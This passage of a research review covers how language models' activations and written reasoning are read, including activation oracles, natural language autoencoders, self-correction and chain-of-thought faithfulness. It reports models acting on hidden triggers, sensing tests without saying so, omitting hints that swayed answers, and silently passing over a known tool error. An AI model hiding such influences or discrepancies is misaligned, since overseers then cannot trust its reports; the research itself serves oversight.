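Readable neurons can also coexist with superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the activation vector, which has to carry information between all the layers, but not in the neurons, where overlap would cause too much noise. Each neuron might then have a clear job, while the vector it adds to remains hard to separate into parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give practical support to the idea that neurons have clear jobs. They found that describing what a model is doing takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons control its behaviour on a grammar task.

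### Networks that answer questions about activations

A different approach leaves the decoding to another language model. Pan and colleagues introduced a task called LatentQA in 2024, in which a model receives activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, the target. The researchers collect vectors *v* from the target and add them to the oracle's own activations *h* at placeholder tokens in a question:

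*h* ← *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

This is concept injection with the strength set so that the added vector is as long as the one already there. Training then rewards correct answers on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions that the target was following, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
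- requests for the words that came just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

The researchers know the right answers because they have the text. But an oracle could also find them by reconstructing the text from the activations, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. Its answers would then reveal nothing about what the target was doing with the text.

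Karvonen and colleagues' best tests avoid this by asking about things that are not in the text. In one, they used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle received activations from prompts that did not contain the word, and it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions hidden in a simple code. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier methods. The oracle had not been trained on activations from either kind of specially trained model.

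Success on such tests is good evidence that the answer came from the activations, but the question can also influence what an oracle says. In later tests of similar oracles at Anthropic, rewording the question changed scores by as much as ten percentage points. When asked why a model had given a particular answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated reason about memorable brand names.

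### Explanations good enough to rebuild an activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question and the need for known answers. Their method uses two networks, both made from copies of the target:

1. The "verbalizer" receives an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
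2. The "reconstructor" reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a good reconstruction, and corrects the reconstructor's errors.

The score is the share of variance the reconstruction explains. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average vector, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Before this training, the two networks learn from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model reading a given text might be thinking about. That alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

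The reward doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, or even to mean what they appear to mean, so the two networks could develop a private code in which the order of the sentences carried information. To check, the researchers shuffled the sentences, paraphrased the paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the paragraphs' ordinary meaning.

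They also tested whether particular claims described something that affected the target. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, changed related words to match, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. When they added the difference between the vectors to Opus's activations, it ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

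The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activations. Opus became much more likely to give an odd number, although the edit had not inserted any numbers.

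These checks support a few claims, but many others in the explanations are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that when the researchers compared explanations of Opus's activations with the text it was reading, claims about the general theme were right 64% of the time and claims about details 24% of the time. The false claims tend to be near misses, such as naming a historical source that the text doesn't mention but plausibly could have. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

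The same post describes a test of whether good reconstruction guarantees good explanations. The experimenters trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal guesses and the other from deliberately false ones. Their final reconstruction scores were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3% of the second one's claims about the text were wrong. Even in the normal version, the share of correct claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

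Part of the reason seems to be that the last paragraph, which describes the final token, accounts for most of the score. Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when told to invent everything else, and an autoencoder that wrote only this paragraph scored 0.67. A high score may therefore show little more than that the explanation identifies the latest word and the rough subject. A more interesting claim in the same explanation, such as that the model suspects a trick, could be invented without lowering the score.

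When the experimenters made every starting guess end with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, training soon removed the demand because it used up space without helping the reconstruction. But a false claim that varies with the text can survive, since the reconstructor can learn what the claim usually goes with.

Claims about a model's beliefs can't be checked against a text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the circumstances and predicted how the explanations should change. They wanted to know whether Opus could tell that it was taking a test. Its explanations mentioned testing in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, but in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned testing in its own words. The explanations tended to mention testing less often when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. The explanations therefore track something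 about how test-like a situation seems, though the researchers warn against treating the percentages as a measure of how strongly Opus believed it was being tested.

### Whether a model reads its own activations best

If a model has privileged access to its own processing, a copy of it should be better at explaining that processing than a different model given the same training. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this by training models to explain their own processing and that of other models. The explanations covered what a feature represents, how altering an activation would change the output, and which parts of the input influenced the answer. In all three areas, a model explained itself better than other models explained it, even when the others were more capable.

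Li and colleagues also found that, for features, an explainer did better the more similar it was to the target. This suggests an explanation for the advantage that doesn't require introspection. Two copies of a model use the same directions for the same concepts, so a copy can already interpret many of the target's vectors, whereas a different model has to learn what they mean. The explainer also changes during its training, so, as they acknowledge, it is not strictly explaining itself.

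Tests that supply no activations give conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model learned from data about its own behaviour and, separately, from data about the other's. Training helped a great deal, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites a similar result in which models estimated their own temperature setting no better than other models'.

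*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite. Researchers asked models to explain their answers and measured how much each explanation helped a separate model predict what the first would do in related cases. A model's own explanations helped more than those of outside models that saw only its inputs and outputs, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of the models could see their own written reasoning, which gave them an unfair advantage, but the Gemma 3 models wrote no such reasoning and their explanations still helped more.

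This is evidence that a model's explanations contain information about it that an outsider lacks. That information need not come from observing the process that produced the answer. For example, a model that favours caution will probably give cautious advice and then mention caution when explaining it, because the same tendency produces both.

### Reading from outside and monitoring from inside

The model that hints at "moon" shows that a model can use information even when an outside reader fails to find it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle missed the secret word 79% of the time, yet the models it was reading could use their words well enough to play the game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a similar case, a model trained to behave differently when a hidden trigger appears. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words, and a verbalizer made from a copy of it might also fail,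 but the trigger still controls what the model does.

An outside reader's success is also weak evidence of self-monitoring, because the reader has abilities of its own. An activation oracle was trained on about a million examples. The target has had no such training, so its later layers may contain nothing that does the same job. A verbalizer might also add inferences that the target never made. Sparse autoencoders and probes are less prone to this because they do much simpler calculations.

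Information can also influence a model without the model being able to report it, though such influence alone does not amount to monitoring. Viswanath, who used a natural language autoencoder for decoding, found that the part of an injected concept outside the J-space affected a Llama model's processing even while the model denied that anything was there.

One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases comes closer. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculating tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an analysis based on sparse features supported this. The explanations first referred to something being incorrect at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy.

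If the verbalizer's explanations are right, Opus internally represented a mismatch between its own result and the tool's, but didn't mention it or obviously act on it. But the verbalizer might have added the idea of an error itself. Researchers could test this with the editing method by strengthening only the part of the activation that corresponds to "incorrect" and checking whether Opus then repeats the calculation or tells the user about the conflict. They would also have to show that the same change has no such effect when the tool's answer agrees with Opus's.

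## Reflection in written and in unwritten reasoning

If Opus had written "the calculator is wrong" before it answered, it could have used that sentence in its next steps, and anyone reading along would have seen it. Many language models now write such remarks in their chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while working on a problem. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. These models offer a natural test of the argument for explicit structures. If reflection needs items that a process can pick out and return to, writing down intermediate steps should help a model catch its own mistakes.

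### How a model can revise a written step

A language model's layers pass their results only upwards, so the bottom layers can't use what the top layers compute until the model writes a word. That word, which took the whole network to compute, becomes the starting point for the next step. Little information can return this way. Llama 3.1 8B chooses from about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits, while the activation vector used to choose it has 4,096 entries.

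Suppose a model has to work out the cost of 3 notebooks at £4 each and a pen at £2:

1. It writes "7 notebooks cost 7 × 4 = 28".
2. As it begins the next line, its attention heads bring in information from that line and from the question, which still contains a 3.
3. It writes "Wait, the problem says 3, not 7", the kind of correction that Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked for in their experiments.
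4. It writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 + 2 = 14".

Noticing the wrong number is monitoring, and redoing the multiplication is control. The model cannot delete the 28, so the correction works only if the model gives the retraction more weight than the mistake in later steps. Models do tend to give later lines more weight, even when those lines are wrong. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) took problems that a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, had solved correctly in writing, and added a line with a wrong answer to the end of its reasoning. The model then gave that answer 69% of the time.

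The notebook error is easy to catch because the question contains the right number, but other slips go uncorrected. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) prints the reasoning of a small model that had to make 18 from 73, 91 and 36. The model tried (73 − 91) + 36, which is a correct solution, but rejected it because it wrote that 73 − 91 is −8 instead of −18 and got 28. It then found (36 + 73) − 91 = 18 and went over that sum three more times, but never returned to the slip.

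### How often models correct themselves

Jia and Mu took correct written solutions from Gemma 2 9B, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue.

| Task | Accuracy before any change | Ignored the error | Corrected it in words | Reached a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
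| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors spread more often when the task was harder for the model, and the kind of error mattered much less than the difficulty. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases in school mathematics, but in 64.5% in the multistep arithmetic from the hard set.

The figures for ignoring and correcting errors are less reliable, because another language model sorted the cases and its classifications changed greatly depending on its instructions. Human annotators usually agreed with the model on which errors had spread, but moved many of the "corrected" cases to "ignored". Written corrections are therefore probably rarer than the table shows.

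Jia and Mu call the written steps on easy problems decorative, since the model gets the right answer whatever they contain. But a model that ignores an error may have detected that the step conflicts with the question and given it less weight without writing anything about it. The experiment cannot distinguish this silent monitoring from never having used the step. Probes could predict from the activations whether the model would ignore, correct or follow an error. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions usually did not change the outcome, although the strongest version did so in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error.

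Models can also correct a mistake attributed to a user or a tool but often miss the identical mistake in their own output, according to evidence reviewed in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Qwen3-14B scored 12% with its reasoning mode off, 87% when the researchers added "Wait", and 84% with its reasoning mode on.

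These models evidently could correct the errors, but nothing prompted them to do so. Writing a step down is therefore not enough, and something must also prompt the model to recheck it. In this experiment the researchers decided that the model should recheck its work, and that decision is the metacognitive part of the task. A reasoning model has learned to write "Wait" on its own. To find out whether it does so because it has detected a problem, researchers would also need to know how often it questions correct steps.

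Existing evidence on whether written reflection corrects mistakes is discouraging. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models write after reaching a first candidate answer. Reflections that turned a wrong answer into a right one usually made up less than 2% of the total, and models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that, among attempts that had already gone wrong, those with self-correction recovered more often, by 39 percentage points. These findings can both be true, because a model that mostly checks easy problems will often be checking answers that are already right, and so will rarely correct one even if its checks are useful after a mistake. The 39-point difference is also only a correlation, and may be partly due to models correcting themselves more often on mistakes that are easy to fix.

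Models do worse when a whole line of thought is wrong. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked, the larger models could almost always tell that a passage of reasoning about an unrelated question did not address the question at hand. But inserting similar passages at the start of a model's own reasoning sharply reduced its accuracy, by 92% of its normal level in the worst case. With short irrelevant passages, the smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest.

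Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures. In 29 of them, the model stopped at least once to reconsider but checked only details within the irrelevant problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after passages that contained mistakes or that solved a slightly altered question. Even then, accuracy reached at most about half its normal level.

The model could recognise the problem when asked, but did not check for it unprompted. Its checks resembled those of the model that kept verifying one sum and never revisited another. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) cite an estimate that a poor start lowers models' performance by nearly 20% and that later checking seldom recovers the loss. They propose that a model should assess a problem's difficulty and choose a strategy before it starts, as Flavell described in people, but they have not tested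 the proposal.

### Whether separate steps make errors easier to find

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether discrete items help. The researchers had eight open models write their reasoning one step at a time, each step a single observation, calculation or deduction. When a model's final answer was wrong, the researchers told it so, and the model identified the first faulty step by number. A program then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

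For comparison, the researchers joined the same steps, word for word, into continuous text and had the models quote the faulty passage. The models corrected 34% more of their wrong solutions when the steps were separate.

This supports the premise that reflection benefits from items a process can pick out again. A step number works much like Dennett's tick on a shoebox, since it carries no information about the step but makes the step easy to find. The result does not show that the items must be sentences, because both conditions used English. The models also had help, since the researchers told them that an answer was wrong and a program removed the bad steps. When the models also had to judge their own answers, the method sometimes outperformed methods that rewrite the whole response and sometimes only matched them.

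### What the written record leaves out

A model can make good use of its written steps even if they are a poor record of how it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 first and explained its method afterwards. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, so one might expect a chain of thought to describe the model's reasoning more accurately.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured it, and checked the reasoning when a model switched to the hinted answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1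 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit such hints more, the models still mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test with twelve open reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to a hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters explained almost none of the variation in these rates.

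Disclosure is not a fixed property of a model. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the earlier figure, perhaps because his hints were more explicit, his criteria were looser or the provider had updated the model. His two scoring methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

Disclosure also depended on the kind of hint. Models disclosed 79.4% of hints that came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those claiming that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Part of that difference may arise because some switches counted as undisclosed weren't caused by the hint. Models switched answers only 650 times after the claim about an earlier conversation, and reordering the options alone produced 186 switches. If a similar number of the 650 would have happened without the hint, the model had nothing to disclose in more than a quarter of them.

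Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, a model may respond to a hint without having any state that represents the hint as an influence, so its failure to mention the hint need not be concealment. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unacknowledged biases and clearly illogical shortcuts in reasoning about ordinary questions, though reasoning models generally did better than others.

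A model can fail to control even the length of its written reasoning. Marjanović and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to solve competition problems using a set number of tokens, from 1,000 to 32,000, and to keep track of the total. It used about 8,000 whatever number they set. They concluded that it cannot monitor the length of its own reasoning, but the experiment measured whether it could control that length. A model might keep an accurate count and still continue past 1,000 tokens. To test monitoring, researchers would need to stop the model partway and ask how much it had written.

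DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded only the answer and its format, so it provided no incentive to keep to a length limit. When Marjanović and colleagues trained a small model with an extra reward for finishing within 100 tokens of its target, it learned to do so but was somewhat less accurate than when trained on the original reward.

Signs of error in the activations can also be absent from the text. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to tell correct reasoning from incorrect. It scored 0.95 on the scale where guessing scores 0.5, and 0.79 after only the first step. The models' own ratings hardly differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for correct reasoning and 4.55 for incorrect.

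Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the hidden signal to improve the answers. They pushed activations along the probe's direction, used the probe to choose among several attempts, prompted the model to correct itself, and copied activations from one run to another. All four methods failed. One possible reason is that the probe partly detects hard problems. Every attempt at the same hard problem would then get a low score, and the probe could not identify the best one. Such a signal would be weak evidence that a particular line of reasoning had gone wrong, so the term "error awareness" may overstate what the probe detects.

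### Reasoning without words

In latent reasoning, a model carries a computation through several steps in its activations instead of in written words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced one influential method, Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Normally, a model turns its final activation vector *h*<sub>t</sub> into a word *w*<sub>t</sub>, and the vector for that word, *E*(*w*<sub>t</sub>), becomes the next input:

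*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *E*(*w*<sub>t</sub>)

Coconut skips the word and feeds the activation vector straight back in:

*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *h*<sub>t</sub>

The researchers first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with these vectors a few at a time. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Coconut solved 34% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 43% for written reasoning. On a logic task that required planning ahead, Coconut scored 97% and written reasoning scored 78%. The researchers suggested that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a word commits the model to one.

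Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and includes a block of layers that it applies over and over before producing each word. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, describe the steps. The model starts from random numbers, *h*<sub>0</sub>, and the block *R* combines the current state with the input *x*:

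*h*<sub>t</sub> = *R*(*h*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*)

By default, Huginn applies the same block of layers to its internal state 32 times, and a small decoder then turns the last state into text. Geiping and colleagues found that more repetitions improved Huginn's answers to reasoning problems without further training.

Work on the designs behind Coconut and Huginn continued in 2026. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) takes up Coconut's approach of feeding vectors back into the model, and *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) takes up Huginn's approach of repeating layers. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work in which rewarding the intermediate states of looped models, and not just their final answers, improved their reasoning. Researchers are also studying whether people can read those states, as the title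 of *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) indicates.

### Error signals that researchers extract

Huginn's unwritten steps contain signs of success and failure. Du and colleagues ran it many times on the same problem from different random starting points and compared the sequences of states. Sequences that led to right answers tended to follow similar paths, while those that led to wrong answers were more scattered. A classifier trained on the states to predict which answers were right scored close to 1 on simple arithmetic problems and about 0.8 on programming problems.

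They then used the classifier to choose among attempts. If it gives an attempt the score *r*, and the best attempt has the score *r*<sub>max</sub>, their method accepts the attempt with probability

φ = exp((*r* − *r*<sub>max</sub>)/β)

The number β determines how strict the selection is. If β is 0.1 and the best score is 0.9, the method always accepts an attempt that scores 0.9, but accepts one that scores 0.6 only about 5% of the time.

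This raised Huginn's accuracy on school mathematics from 32.6% to 38.5%, compared with 33.3% from taking the most common answer. The classifier must therefore have distinguished good attempts from bad ones at the same problem, which Yuan and colleagues' probe apparently could not do. When the model had to evaluate its answers in words, accuracy fell to 26.2%, so the states contained information that its verbal judgments did not use. The method also worked on ordinary language models, so such signals are not unique to latent reasoning.

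However, the monitoring took place outside Huginn. Du and colleagues trained the classifier on correct answers and wrote the rule that used its scores. Their experiment does not show that the repeated block responds to the same information, for example by changing course when a sequence of states starts to look like a failure.

### Signals that affect how long a system computes

Stopping rules come closer to self-monitoring, because they change the computation itself. Geiping and colleagues showed that Huginn could stop repeating its block once another repetition hardly changed its prediction for the next word. This saves computation on easy words, but the model's state can also stabilize when the answer is wrong. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the states nearly stopped changing by the last few steps whether or not the answer was right.

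A network can also learn when to stop. In 2016, the computer scientist Alex Graves described a recurrent network with a unit that reads the current state after each repetition and produces a number between 0 and 1. The network stops when these numbers add up to about 1. If they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it stops after three repetitions. Training rewards accuracy and penalises extra repetitions, so the network learns to balance the two.

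This is an unwritten signal that the system itself acts on. It has the same structure as Nelson and Narens's loop, since information about the state of the computation determines whether the computation continues. It is unclear what the number represents. A network could learn to spend longer on inputs that look complicated, which would mean monitoring the problem rather than its own progress. Researchers could test for this by disturbing the network's state halfway through an easy problem. A unit that tracked progress would then trigger more repetitions, even though the input had not changed.

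Developers can teach a similar trade-off for written reasoning. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a chain of thought *z* for how much it raises the probability of the correct answer *y* to a question *x*, minus a cost γ for each of its *l*(*z*) tokens:

reward = log *P*(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log *P*(*y* | *x*) − γ *l*(*z*)

Suppose training imposes a total penalty of 0.2 for 200 tokens of reasoning. If those tokens raise the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain in log probability is about 0.59, which exceeds the penalty. If they raise it from 0.9 to 0.98, the gain is about 0.09, which does not. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones. So a model can learn to reason longer when it needs to, whether or not it reasons in words, if training rewards this.

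### What writing contributes

The most obvious benefit of writing out reasoning is memory, but memory doesn't require words. Coconut's vectors stay in the context, where later steps can use them. Huginn is more limited, because each repetition replaces the previous state. After 32 repetitions, it cannot go back and check the fifth for an error, while a model with a written solution can reread its earlier steps.

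A model can also re-examine the same content without words, since Huginn's block processes its own earlier result at every repetition. Written reasoning has an advantage here only if the model returns to the right place, and in the experiments with "Wait" and with irrelevant passages, it often didn't.

The best evidence that writing helps reflection concerns the division of reasoning into separate steps. Samanta and colleagues' models could point to a single step, and a program could remove it without disturbing the rest. The drawback is that each word commits the model to one option, which may be why Coconut did better on the planning task.

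Legible reasoning mainly benefits the people who read it. They can find errors, reward good steps or object to a bad plan, even though the record is incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* warns that latent reasoning could widen the gap between what a model does and what its text reveals. But a network does not need human-readable steps to revise its reasoning, and in principle it could return to a numbered vector as easily as to a numbered sentence.

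Researchers could test whether reflection benefits from language or just from discrete symbols by training three versions of the same network. One would reason in words, one in discrete tokens that mean nothing to people, and one in continuous vectors, all with the same capacity to store earlier steps. Researchers would then alter one step and measure how often each version went back and repaired it. If the meaningless tokens worked as well as words, and both worked better than vectors, the benefit would come from using discrete symbols, not from language.
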